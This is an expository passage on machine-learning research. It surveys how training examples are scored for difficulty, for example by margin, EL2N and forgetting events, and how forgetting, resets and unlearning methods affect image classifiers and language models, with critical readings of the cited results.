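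EL2N ("error L2 norm") is the straight-line distance between the model's probabilities and a perfect answer, which gives the labelled class 1 and every other class 0. For the hairless cat, that is √((0.40 − 1)² + 0.35² + 0.25²) = 0.74. A high value means the example is difficult. Paul and colleagues introduced the score in 2021 for discarding data early, so it can be computed near the start of training. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, computed it after 20 of 160 passes through the data. Averaging it over ten runs of that length takes about a quarter more computation than one full run.

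The hairless cat and the mislabelled cat get similar scores, although the developer wants to keep the first and remove the second. The sign of the margin separates them here, but only because of the numbers chosen. If the model had rated "dog" most likely for the hairless cat, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, its margin would be −0.41 and its EL2N 0.87, and it would look worse than the mislabelled cat on both scores. Both scores depend only on how far the model's answer is from the label. That distance can be large because the label is wrong, or because the model has had few chances to learn the right answer.

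### Scores computed from the course of training

Other scores use the history of the model's answers. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counts forgetting events, which occur when the model classifies an example correctly and then wrongly the next time. If the model's answers to a photograph over seven passes are wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, the photograph has two forgetting events.

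Checking every example after every update would take far too much computation, so each example is checked only when it comes up in training, which can miss some events. The measurement then takes one training run plus some bookkeeping. The ranking of examples was very stable after 75 of 200 passes. A smaller network can also rank examples for a larger one; a network that trains in two hours gave a usable ranking for one that takes eight.

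About 31% of the photographs in CIFAR-10 had no forgetting events in any of five runs. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the labels at random, the examples forgotten most often had changed labels, and every example that the model learned and never forgot had its original label. But the model also forgot most correctly labelled photographs at some point, particularly those with unusual features.

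Learning time, a simpler score from the same kind of run, is the first training pass after which the model always gives the example's labelled answer.

*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) defines an example's consistency score as the chance that a model trained on a random sample of the other data gives the labelled answer. A low score means a difficult example. This is nearly the second term of the memorisation score. A large network usually fits almost all its training labels, so the first term is close to 1 and the memorisation score is roughly 1 minus the consistency score. The two scores also take a similar amount of compute, and a developer could calculate both from the 4,000 models that Feldman and Zhang trained.

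Prediction depth, which Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur introduced in 2021, measures the layer at which a single trained network's prediction for a photograph becomes stable. At each layer, the developer finds the training photographs whose activations are most similar to that photograph's and takes a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the first layer at which the vote matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it at every later layer. It might be layer 3 of 18 for a typical cat and layer 15 for a hairless one. The score needs no further training, but the developer has to store and search the whole training set's activations at every layer. It also matters for methods that reset the later layers, because it ties difficulty to a place in the network.

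### How far the scores agree

Wu and colleagues were testing whether it helps to train on easy examples first, so they needed to know whether different scores of easiness give similar rankings. They compared six scores on CIFAR-10: the error after ten passes and the learning time, each for two networks, and two versions of the consistency score. All six rankings were highly correlated.

One network was an exception. After 180 passes through the training data, its error on the training examples no longer correlated with the other scores, probably because it had memorised nearly all the examples and its error was close to zero on almost all of them. A developer who has to remove something often has only the finished model, and its error on the training data may be a poor measure of difficulty. In that case she needs copies of the model saved earlier in training, or a new training run.

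Kwok and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 40 times and compared a wider range of scores. After averaging over runs, even the score that agreed least with the others had rank correlations above 0.6, and a single common factor accounted for about 85% of the variation. They conclude that a score that takes little compute can often replace one that takes much more. The results also mean that a new score's high correlation with an established one is unimpressive, since nearly any two difficulty scores correlate. Combining several scores will not separate the hairless cat from the mislabelled one, because most of them confuse the two in the same way.

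The position of an individual example is much less reliable. Kwok and colleagues averaged scores over five runs, then did the same with five new runs. The median example moved 1,500 to 5,000 places in a ranking of 50,000, or 3–10% of the dataset, depending on the score. When they split the data into an easier and a harder half, 5–20% of the examples switched halves between the two sets of runs. Difficult examples, where a developer would look for her forget set, generally varied the most between runs.

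Toneva and colleagues report more reassuring results. Their forgetting counts had an average correlation of 0.89 between runs, and 0.98 between two groups of five runs when the counts were summed within each group. These results don't conflict with the others, because a correlation over a whole dataset can be high while single examples move by thousands of places. A developer can use these rankings to tell whether one group of a thousand photographs is harder than another, but she should not rely on them to decide whether a particular photograph belongs in the forget set, at least not without more runs or a look at the photograph.

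An example's difficulty also depends on the kind of network. Kwok and colleagues compared two families of image classifiers, ResNet and VGG, and found statistically significant differences in difficulty for many examples. For most of the scores, the values for eight well-chosen photographs were enough to tell which family a network belonged to. Wu and colleagues found, across 142 combinations of network and training method, that networks of the same family learn photographs in a similar order, and that the order differs more between families. The order of presentation also has an effect: when they trained on the hardest examples first, the network learned difficult photographs sooner. So the developer should compute scores on the kind of network she intends to change, trained in the same way.

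### Wrong label, rare or complex

Kwok and colleagues found their common factor in examples the model had trained on, and they suspect that a second one appears when an example is held out. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) get extra information by continuing to train the model on other data and observing what it forgets.

To measure second-split forgetting time, a developer splits the training data into two halves, trains a network on the first until it predicts every label there correctly, and then trains the same network on only the second. The forgetting time of a first-half example is the pass over the second half after which the network never again predicts that example's label. The two stages together take about as much computation as one ordinary training run on all the data, but they score only the first half, so the developer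 has to repeat the procedure with the halves swapped to score the rest.

The second half of the cat data contains hundreds of ordinary cats labelled "cat". Training on them also pushes the model's answer for the mislabelled cat towards "cat", so the model soon stops calling it a chair. The second half has hardly any hairless cats, so training on it has little effect on the model's answer for the hairless cat, and the model forgets that answer slowly. A third kind of difficult example is complex but not rare, such as a cluttered street scene among plain ones. The second half contains more scenes like it, and training on them keeps the model's answer correct. Maini and colleagues proved that a simplified linear model behaves this way, although with unlimited training it eventually forgets the rare examples too.

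They then tested each cause separately:

- For wrong labels, they changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10. The network learned many of the changed examples at the same time as correct ones, but forgot them much faster in the second stage.
- For complexity, they mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with handwritten digits, which are much simpler, and added wrong labels to both. The network learned many of the photographs as slowly as the mislabelled examples, but forgetting times separated the two clearly.
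- For rarity, they built classes out of subgroups with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 examples. Learning time depended strongly on the size of the subgroup, and forgetting time hardly at all.

A language model trained to classify film reviews behaved similarly. One of the first sentences it forgot was "Lacks depth", which the dataset labels as positive.

The next table shows how well several scores find randomly changed labels. Each figure is the chance that a mislabelled example ranks as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet.

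| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forgetting events | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.781 |
| Learning time | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 |
| Share of passes with the labelled answer | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Confidence in the labelled answer over training | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
| Learning and forgetting time combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

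In Maini and colleagues' figures, an older score is slightly ahead of theirs on four of the five datasets they tried, although they write that theirs beats the older ones on all five. Combining learning time and forgetting time does best, or ties for best, on all five. The count of forgetting events does worse than guessing on CIFAR-100, which is surprising given Toneva and colleagues' experiment. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a network often learns a mislabelled example only near the end of training, and then has little time left to forget it.

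The developer gains little from the second stage if she only wants to find random label errors. The reason to use it is that its mistakes do less damage. When Maini and colleagues removed the earliest-forgotten photographs from CIFAR-10 with added label errors, a model trained on the rest did better on new photographs. Removing the latest-learned photographs did not help much more than removing photographs at random. When no errors had been added, removing the latest-learned photographs was worse than removing photographs at random, presumably because many of them were rare and useful.

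The separation has limits, because the proof assumes that the different groups of examples have nothing in common. A hairless cat that resembles a dog breaks this assumption, since every dog in the second half pushes the model towards mislabelling the cat. Something similar happened with a network trained to tell horses from aeroplanes. The first photographs it forgot included horses against blue sky and planes against green backgrounds, all correctly labelled. The network had relied on the background, a shortcut that works for most of the data. A developer who treated early forgetting as proof of a wrong label would delete the examples that best counteract this shortcut.

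The second stage also needs a sensible learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), because the model forgets nothing if the rate is very small and everything if it is very large. At ordinary rates, forgetting times from different runs had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.52 for learning times.

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, ran the broadest comparison, covering 13 scoring methods, eight kinds of difficulty and more than 14,000 experimental set-ups. They left out second-split forgetting because it needs additional data. They started from CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits, both of which have very few wrong labels, made some examples difficult in a known way, and checked whether each method ranked those examples as hard.

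| Cause of difficulty | How they produced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label at random | Any other class, with equal probability | Among the easiest to detect |
| Plausible wrong label | A car labelled as a truck | Much harder, but distance from the centre of the labelled class works very well |
| Unrelated image | A photograph among the digits | Among the easiest to detect |
| Altered image | Added noise or changed texture | Best suited to methods that compare images or their altered copies |
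| Unusual but valid image | An object partly cut off or magnified | Among the hardest to detect |

The margin and the model's confidence, both averaged over training, did best overall. Methods based on gradients, which measure how strongly an example affects the weight updates, did well when few examples were difficult but fell behind as the share of difficult examples grew. Every method got worse as that share approached one half, so Seedat and colleagues recommend these scores only where difficult examples are a small minority. The broad findings also held on chest X-rays that several radiologists had checked.

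Most other tests of these scores, including Maini and colleagues', use labels changed at random, which are easier to detect than plausible mistakes. Human annotators tend to make plausible mistakes, so the scores probably detect real label errors less well than the figures in the earlier table suggest.

The comparison also doesn't show that any method can tell the causes of difficulty apart. Seedat and colleagues mostly introduced one cause at a time and tested whether a method could pick out those examples from ordinary ones. A method that does well on both wrong labels and unusual images gives high difficulty to both, which is the problem with the hairless cat. They say that these methods cannot identify which kind of difficulty a dataset contains, so someone has to know that already or look at the examples.

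### Hard to learn and hard to remove

An example that was hard to learn is not necessarily hard to remove. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) measured the difficulty of removal directly. Their task is untraining, and they rate each removal with the same score as Zhao and Triantafillou, where 1 means a perfect match with the retrained model.

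One experiment compared three forget sets of 3,000 photographs each, with the lowest, middling and highest memorisation scores. For most removal methods, the more memorised the photographs were, the less closely the resulting model matched one retrained without them. The original model, with nothing removed, already matched the retrained model well on the least memorised photographs and very badly on the most memorised.

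Two methods, Random-label and SalUn, showed the reverse. Both train the model to give random labels to the forget examples, but SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for them. This suits highly memorised photographs, many of which a retrained model would get wrong anyway. On the least memorised ones, it pushed accuracy far below the retrained model's. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated each group in a mixed forget set differently. They did nothing about the least memorised photographs, trained further on the retain set for the middle group, and used SalUn for the most memorised. On CIFAR-10, this scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 for the best single method they applied to the whole set at once.

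They also found that removal gets harder when the forget and retain sets are entangled, meaning the network represents them similarly. To measure entanglement, they take each photograph's activations just before the final layer and divide the spread within the two sets by the squared distances of the sets' averages from the overall average. If the spread stays the same, halving the distance between the two averages quadruples the entanglement. All the methods they tested did worse on highly entangled sets, and the relabelling methods did very badly. If a photograph to be forgotten lies close to one to be kept, training the model to mislabel the first will probably make it mislabel the second too.

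Their result on memorisation seems to contradict second-split forgetting, in which the model loses mislabelled examples first. This is probably partly because most highly memorised photographs in CIFAR-10 are not mislabelled. Seedat and colleagues estimate that less than 0.5% of the labels are wrong, or fewer than 250 of the 50,000 training photographs, so the 3,000 most memorised must be mainly rare ones, which the model forgets slowly. The further training also differs, because Maini and colleagues continue on new photographs, whereas a removal method usually has only a retain set that the model already fits, and training on that changes the model much less.

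The difficulty ranking can reverse when the developer wants unlearning. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the least memorised photographs was hard to lower and keep low. One method never lowered it, and SalUn lowered it at first, but removing the next group of photographs restored it. This does no harm in untraining, which hardly has to change such examples, but it is a failure if the examples represent a pattern that the model should lose altogether.

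For language models, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, try to predict difficulty of removal from the network's internal connections. An example's circuit is the set of connections that most affect the model's answer to it. They first run trial removals to find one group of examples that the model loses easily and another that it keeps, and extract a circuit for each group. A new example's score depends on how similar its own circuit is to the easy circuit (s_E) and to the hard one (s_H):

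difficulty = (1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H))

With similarities of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.6 to the hard one, the difficulty is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33.

They tested the score on TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured success as 100 minus the percentage overlap between the model's answers and the original ones. Averaged over four removal methods, success was 57.8 for the standard forget set, 43.7 for a set chosen to be hard and 61.1 for one chosen to be easy. Depending on the method, the hard set scored 10.2 to 18.3 points lower than the standard set. The drop was smallest for GradDiff, even though the trial removals used a similar objective, so the score's predictions were not limited to that method.

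Connections in the early and middle layers were more common in easy circuits, and connections nearer the output were more common in hard ones, but the two groups overlapped a lot. The connection whose frequency differed most appeared in 46.6% of easy circuits and 22.6% of hard ones.

Cheng and colleagues can score an example before removing it, but only after running trial removals, which they repeated five times to get stable groups. They present the score as available before any removal, which is true only of the example being scored. Building the reference circuits took about an hour for a forget set of 10% of the data, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the set's size. They consider the method practical for a forget set but not for a whole training set.

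Cheng and colleagues also compared their score with an earlier one, memory removal difficulty, which rates an example as hard to remove if small random changes to the weights barely affect the model's answer. The correlation between the two was −0.27, so examples that one score rates as hard tend, if anything, to be rated as easier by the other. They take this to mean that the scores capture different information. It could also mean that one score is a poor guide to removal, but they did not build forget sets from the older score, so their results can't show which one. Scores for difficulty of learning agree on a ranking, but these two scores for difficulty of removal do not, so a developer would do better to try her chosen method on a small part of the forget set first.

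## Using difficult examples to decide what a network forgets

A developer who has ranked her training examples by difficulty still has to decide which weights to change. Zhou and colleagues proposed damaging the trained network in a way that should mostly weaken what it learned from difficult examples, training it again on the same data, and repeating the cycle several times. They call the method forget-and-relearn and each cycle a generation.

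### Forgetting as a step in training

The damaging step has a precise definition. Let N be a network trained on the data D, Acc(N) its accuracy on D, and C the accuracy of an untrained network. A change f, which may involve random choices U, is a forgetting operation if

Pr[Acc(f(N, U)) < Acc(N)] = 1 whenever Acc(N) > C, and I(f(N, U); D) > 0

where I is the mutual information, which is above zero as long as the changed network still carries some trace of D. In words, the change must always lower training accuracy without erasing everything. For ordinary networks, it is enough to check that the accuracy afterwards lies between chance and its earlier value. With ten equally common classes, a change that takes a network from 100% to 60% qualifies. Replacing every weight with a random number does not, because nothing of the training is left.

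Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that retraining strengthens the features that survive each round of damage and prove useful again under the new conditions it creates. If the developer can make desirable features survive, she can steer the network towards them. The network returns to its previous solution if it forgets too little, and makes no progress from one generation to the next if it forgets too much.

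The definition does not require the lost information to be bad, so a proxy is used to choose what the network should lose. For image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues chose features associated with memorised examples, because earlier research had linked easy examples to simple features that generalise, and difficult ones to features that take up more of the network's capacity and often amount to memorisation. They measured difficulty as a proxy for memorisation, which was itself a proxy for whatever hurts generalisation. The hairless cat is a problem for the second proxy, because memorising it is both necessary and desirable.

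They acknowledged that they use difficulty "only as a proxy" for information that is "more complex, brittle, and specialized". They still want the network to learn the difficult examples, and in their method it relearns them after each round of forgetting.

In *Simulated Annealing in Early Layers Leads to Better Generalization*, Sarfi, Karimpour and colleagues (2023) later compared forget-and-relearn with other ways of training and reported that all their models ended with 100% accuracy on the training data. So if a photograph of a cat labelled "chair" stays in the data, the network will again classify it as a chair by the end of training. Forget-and-relearn may change how a network fits its examples, but a developer who wants to remove the effect of a wrong label still has to correct the label or take the photograph out before relearning.

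### What damage erases first

To test whether damaging a network lowers its accuracy more on difficult examples, Zhou and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits. At every training step they copied it, damaged the copy, and compared the copy's accuracy on two groups of training images. In one experiment, the difficult group was the 10% of each batch with the smallest margin, defined as the gap between the two largest logits regardless of the label. In another, they gave 10% of the images random labels and compared those with the rest.

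One kind of damage replaces a random subset of the weights with new random values. The other sets the smallest weights to zero and returns the rest to their values from before training. Under both, the network lost more accuracy on the difficult or mislabelled images than on the others, even when it had classified every image in both groups correctly before the damage.

On CIFAR-10, with larger networks, returning the weights to their starting values reduced accuracy almost to chance for both groups, so the difference between them nearly vanished. The difference reappeared when the researchers instead returned the weights to their values from three passes into training.

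They also damaged a finished ImageNet classifier, using only training photographs that it had classified correctly, so that both groups started at 100%.

| Damage | Accuracy on easy photographs | Accuracy on difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of weights replaced at random | 45.6% | 17.9% |
| Smallest 50% of weights set to zero | 89.8% | 47.3% |
| Smallest 30% set to zero | 99.7% | 80.1% |
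| Smallest 20% set to zero | 100% | 90.3% |

Part of this result is built into the definition of difficulty. A small margin means the two leading classes are nearly tied, so a small disturbance can flip the answer. Damage that lowers the top logit by 0.2 changes the class of a photograph whose leading logits are 5.1 and 5.0, but not of one whose leading logits are 9 and 2. The experiment with random labels is better evidence, because the researchers picked those images without looking at the margin. But random labels are easier to detect than plausible mistakes, and neither experiment separates wrong labels from rare but correct examples such as the hairless cat.

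### A game in which the bad part is known

Zhou and colleagues' other setting doesn't need a proxy of this kind. Two networks play a game in which a sender describes an object's shape and colour in a two-symbol message, and a receiver has to pick the object out of several. The researchers want the code to be compositional, which means that each symbol always stands for the same thing. In one such code, a red circle is "dc", a red square "ds" and a blue circle "lc". If the messages are shuffled, the same three objects might be "ua", "rc" and "gc". The shuffled code works just as well for objects the networks have practised on, but doesn't help with a combination they have never seen.

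The researchers trained a sender to use the compositional code for 16 of 32 objects and the shuffled code for the other 16, then damaged copies of it as before. All four kinds of damage removed more of the shuffled code than of the compositional code.

They then let both networks develop a code from scratch. In 2019, Li and Bowling had periodically replaced the receiver with an untrained one, arguing that regularly introducing new receivers favours codes that are easy to teach. Zhou and colleagues instead reset part of the weights of both networks, so neither went back to being completely untrained. They measured topographic similarity, the correlation between how different two objects are and how different their messages are. It was higher with partial resets than with Li and Bowling's method or no resets.

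In the first of these experiments, anyone can tell whether a message belongs to the bad code, so the researchers can check directly that the damage removes what it should. With photographs, nobody can list the bad features. The researchers can check that the examples picked out by the proxy lose accuracy and that the finished network does better on new photographs, but neither check establishes that the information lost in between was harmful.

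### Later-layer forgetting

Zhou and colleagues built their image method on knowledge evolution, which Taha and colleagues published in 2021. That method picks a fixed part of the weights before training, without regard to difficulty, and replaces it with fresh random values at the start of every generation. Zhou and colleagues wanted to aim the reset at difficult examples, and they used prediction depth to do it. Networks tend to settle their answers to difficult examples only in the later layers, so the researchers reasoned that resetting those layers would remove the information about such examples more precisely. The procedure, later-layer forgetting, is short:

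1. Train the network in the usual way, in most of their experiments for 200 passes through the data.
2. Choose a layer L. Keep all the weights before it, and replace the weights in L and every later layer with new random values.
3. Train the whole network again for the same number of passes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same L, for example ten times.

They chose L by trying at most six candidates on validation data. For Flower, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower with only ten training photographs per kind, each reset replaced 75% of the network's weights.

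The next table gives the percentage accuracy of a network called ResNet18 on new photographs. All versions used label smoothing, which trains towards slightly softened labels to reduce overfitting. The versions in the last three columns had the same amount of training, ten generations more than those in the first.

| Dataset | One generation | Longer training, no resets | Knowledge evolution | Later-layer forgetting |
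|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 51.02 | 66.89 | 63.25 | 70.87 |
| Birds | 58.92 | 70.50 | 66.51 | 72.47 |
| Aircraft | 57.16 | 65.29 | 63.32 | 70.82 |
| Indoor scenes | 56.04 | 61.29 | 59.58 | 64.40 |
| Dog breeds | 63.64 | 66.19 | 63.86 | 68.51 |

Later-layer forgetting does best on all five datasets. On Flower, though, longer training accounts for about 16 of the 20 points of improvement, and the resets add the other four.

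Knowledge evolution does worse than training for longer, contrary to what Taha and colleagues had claimed. Zhou and colleagues found that the likely reason is that its resets left training accuracy close to 100% after the first couple of generations, so by their definition it was no longer forgetting anything. Because it hardly forgets, it is also a poor control for the method in the table that does. Testing the proxy requires comparing two methods that forget equally much, only one of which targets difficult examples.

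A method that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues developed at the same time comes a little closer. It follows a fixed schedule, resetting one layer fewer in each generation, so there is no need to choose L. After eight added generations, it was within two points of later-layer forgetting on all five datasets, so the exact choice of layers does not seem to matter much.

Later-layer forgetting brought no significant gain on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. One strong network reached 95.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with it and 96.32% with equally long ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 80.95% and 81.29%. Zhou and colleagues had expected the method to work mainly where each class has few examples, and they note that finer tuning might have helped. But the method did help on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, which has 500 training examples per class, the same number as CIFAR-100.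 Both datasets contain difficult examples, so if the features tied to such examples were harmful in general, it is hard to see why resetting the later layers would help on only one of them.

### Removing something bad, or practising under new conditions?

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if later-layer forgetting works because it discards undesirable information, then discarding desirable information should do harm. To test this, they reset the early layers instead when training on the Flower dataset. The network did worse than with either later-layer forgetting or long ordinary training.

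This fits the proxy, but it fits another explanation equally well. The early layers might simply be getting better from one generation to the next, in which case resetting them throws the progress away. Three further experiments on Flower bear on this:

- The researchers froze the early layers after the first generation and went on resetting and retraining the later ones. Accuracy did not improve significantly.
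- They trained the early layers in every generation, but filled the later ones, apart from the output layer, with new random values each time and left them untrained. Accuracy still improved significantly.
- They repeated this with the same random values in every generation. The result was much worse than with new ones.

If the benefit came from clearing information about difficult examples out of the later layers, the first experiment should have worked, since it clears out exactly that information. Its failure can't be explained by the later layers memorising those examples again during retraining, because they also do this in ordinary later-layer forgetting, where accuracy rises. In the second experiment, the untrained later layers hold no information about any example, yet accuracy still improves as long as the random values keep changing.

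So the early layers seem to improve because they are trained with a different set of later layers in each generation, which favours features that are useful whatever comes after them. Zhou and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. It supports the half of their hypothesis that concerns relearning, but gives little support to the idea that difficulty shows where the bad information is. Difficulty may still have led them to suitable layers, in the sense that a network can safely lose them, but that is a weaker claim than that the layers' contents are harmful.

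Sarfi and colleagues provide more evidence for this reading. Their method disturbs the early layers, which someone following the difficulty proxy would want to protect. For the first quarter of each generation, they adjust the early layers in small steps to increase the error on the training data, while the later layers train normally. Then they train all the layers normally. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy reached 59.22% after ten generations, compared with 56.92% for later-layer forgetting. When they increased the error through the later layers instead, accuracy fell to 41.05%, below the 49.27% from long ordinary training. Increasing the error does a different kind of damage from a reset, so this result does not refute later-layer forgetting, but it counts against the idea that the gain depends on disrupting the layers where difficult examples are settled.

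### What the better score concealed

Sarfi and colleagues also tested whether networks trained with later-layer forgetting had learned features that are useful on other datasets. They took networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on each of the five smaller datasets. The first row gives accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet itself. Its figures for ordinary training and later-layer forgetting are identical to those Zhou and colleagues had published, so they do not count as a second confirmation.

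| Tested on | 160 passes | 1,600 passes | Later-layer forgetting | Disturbing early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 54.37 | 49.27 | 56.92 | 59.22 |
| Flower | 34.31 | 26.96 | 22.84 | 45.68 |
| Birds | 6.49 | 8.07 | 5.33 | 8.49 |
| Aircraft | 6.24 | 6.30 | 4.65 | 9.81 |
| Indoor scenes | 25.67 | 24.85 | 23.80 | 35.37 |
| Dog breeds | 8.99 | 11.53 | 8.69 | 12.61 |

Compared with short ordinary training, later-layer forgetting improved accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by 2.55 points but lowered it on Flower from 34.31% to 22.84%. Long training without resets accounts for more than half of that drop. However, later-layer forgetting came last on all five new datasets, including the two where long training clearly helped.

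The losses were often larger on images unlike the training photographs. With five labelled examples per class, accuracy at recognising crop diseases was 77.05% after short training, 57.10% after long training and 53.55% after later-layer forgetting. For satellite images the figures were 71.74%, 53.40% and 60.69%, so later-layer forgetting reduced accuracy less than the same amount of plain training did.

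Sarfi and colleagues suggest that repeatedly resetting the later layers pushes task-specific information into the early ones, and transfer to a new task depends mostly on early and middle layers. Zhou and colleagues had taken the same shift as a good sign. After later-layer forgetting, their network's answers could be read off at earlier layers, and they concluded that it was handling difficult examples with "simpler and more general features". The transfer results count against "more general". Yet Sarfi and colleagues' method made answers readable at even earlier layers, and its features transferred best. So we evidently can't tell whether features are general from prediction depth, the layer at which answers can first be read off.

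A developer who tested only on new photographs from the original collection would have seen an improvement and stopped testing. If she expects anyone to adapt the model to other uses, she also needs to test it on other data.

### Where memorisation sits

Later-layer forgetting is based on the assumption that a network stores what it has memorised in its later layers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on several kinds of image classifier, including ResNets and a vision transformer. They mislabelled 10% of the training images and measured memorisation by how well a network reproduced the wrong labels.

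They first measured how strongly each group of examples pulled on each layer during training. The mislabelled tenth of the images pulled about as hard as all the correctly labelled ones together, and mostly in the opposite direction. The effect was similar in all layers.

Next, the researchers took a trained network and returned one layer at a time to its state earlier in training. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on how the network classified the mislabelled images, even when they were rewound to a point before the network had learned most of those labels. The layers that mattered varied with the network and the dataset, and were largely the same ones that mattered for correctly labelled images.

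One test reset a single layer, froze all the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network went back to giving nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the retraining had used none of those images. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to produce the wrong labels. If the wrong labels do not come back, the other layers may still hold that information, because retraining may have arrived at a different solution.

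These results can be reconciled with prediction depth, which records where an answer becomes readable. That need not be where the network stores the information behind it. An early layer could shift the mislabelled cat's activations slightly towards "chair", and ordinary later layers could then amplify the shift until the answer flips. These tests also differ from later-layer forgetting, because Maini and colleagues changed one layer or one block of layers at a time, while Zhou and colleagues reset all the later layers together. Several later layers could each be dispensable, but not all at once. Resetting them all certainly removes a lot, but a developer can't count on it to remove what the network has memorised and leave the rest.

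Maini and colleagues found memorisation concentrated in small numbers of neurons. For each of 2,000 images, they switched off the most influential neurons one after another until the network's answer changed. (Their "neuron" is usually a channel, a group of units that detect the same feature in different parts of the image.) On average, they had to switch off 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. In both cases, the neurons were scattered over many layers.

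That suggested a way to decide in advance where memorisation goes. In example-tied dropout, some neurons in every layer are active throughout training, and each training example also has a few neurons that are active only when that example comes up. After training, the developer switches off all the example-specific neurons. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy on the mislabelled photographs from 99.3% to 3.1%, and raised accuracy on new photographs from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training photographs fell from 99.9% to 90.8%.

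If the training set was the usual 50,000 photographs, the network lost about 4,800 wrong labels and about 4,100 labels that the researchers had counted as correct. Most of the photographs in the second group were unusual, ambiguous, or mislabelled in the original collection. Example-tied dropout is far more precise than resetting layers, but it still treats photographs of hairless cats much like mislabelled photographs. The developer also has to adopt it before training, so she can't use it on a model she already has.

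### Language models and two other proxies

Two later methods apply to language models the idea that forgetting can help learning. Both define the undesirable part by what happens when the model trains on material that the developer wants it to learn, rather than using difficulty or memorisation as a proxy.

Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*, start from the suspicion that some of what a model learned in its original training gets in the way of a new task. They call their method Learning With Forgetting. The original training data are usually unavailable, so they put questions from other subjects to the model and use its own answers to represent what it knows. They then give each answer x a "forgetting confidence":

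FC(x) = ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − α gᵢ(x) − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is one of the model's original weights, θᵢ* is the same weight after ordinary fine-tuning on the new task, and Fᵢ is an estimate of how much that weight matters for the task. The term θᵢ − α gᵢ(x) is the weight's value after one small training step on x. A high score means learning x would leave the important weights far from the values that suit the new task. Suppose a weight with importance 4 starts at 1.0 and fine-tuning moves it to 1.5. A text that would lower it to 0.9 scores ½ · 4 · 0.6² = 0.72, and one that would raise it to 1.1 scores 0.32.

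During fine-tuning, the model unlearns one high-scoring text for every seven examples it learns. Jiang and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with one billion weights and five tasks: school maths, elementary science, judging a sentence's sentiment, dentistry and psychology. When they drew the unlearned texts from all four other subjects, average accuracy on the new task rose from 39.12% to 40.91%. Accuracy rose most in psychology, from 46.42% to 50.10%, and by only about half a percentage point in dentistry. A model with eight billion weights also improved on every task.

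Jiang and colleagues ran a control that later-layer forgetting lacks, in which they unlearned the texts with the lowest scores instead of the highest. Results were worse on average and varied more, with some severe drops. This suggests that the score carries information, but unlearning low-scoring texts did not always do harm, and they call the score a heuristic.

The schedule mattered at least as much. When the same proportion of unlearning was placed at random points in training, accuracy fell on four of the five tasks. When all of it was done before fine-tuning, accuracy on science fell by 74% of its original value. If the benefit came simply from removing knowledge that conflicts with the task, moving the same steps should not turn gains into losses so easily.

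Sometimes the model lost the answer format rather than the knowledge. In about half the combinations, accuracy on the forgotten subject dropped by nearly 100%, which a developer looking only at accuracy would take for thorough removal. But the maths problems require a number, while the other four tasks offer lettered options. A model that had learned maths and unlearned science worked through a psychology question and then answered 75, which was not one of the options. It had learned the most obvious difference between the two sets of texts, their format, and had stopped choosing a letter. Jiang and colleagues call this superficial forgetting.

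Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting*, apply a proxy to individual tokens in the fine-tuning data. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on a separate part of the data. A token's quality score is its error under the original model minus its error under this copy, so tokens that became easier to predict score higher. If a token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, its score is ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69. If it falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the score is −0.11. They label the best-scoring 70% of tokens positive and the rest negative. They then train the original model to predict the positive tokens and not to predict the negative ones, giving the negative tokens a weight that grows during training.

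The next table gives the average percentage score on five tests, which cover truthfulness, yes-or-no questions, logic, multilingual questions and maths problems. The column for ignored tokens shows results for the model trained on only the best-scoring half of the tokens.

| Llama model | All tokens | Low-scoring tokens ignored | Negative tokens forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 30.37 | 32.35 | 34.86 |
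| 3 billion | 46.90 | 48.78 | 52.18 |
| 8 billion | 51.02 | 55.06 | 59.27 |

These gains are much larger than Jiang and colleagues', and actively forgetting tokens works better than leaving them out. This also holds when both versions use the same 70%, where the middle model scores 52.18% with forgetting and 48.39% without it. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because Taheri and colleagues chose the forgetting strength by its results on these same tests.

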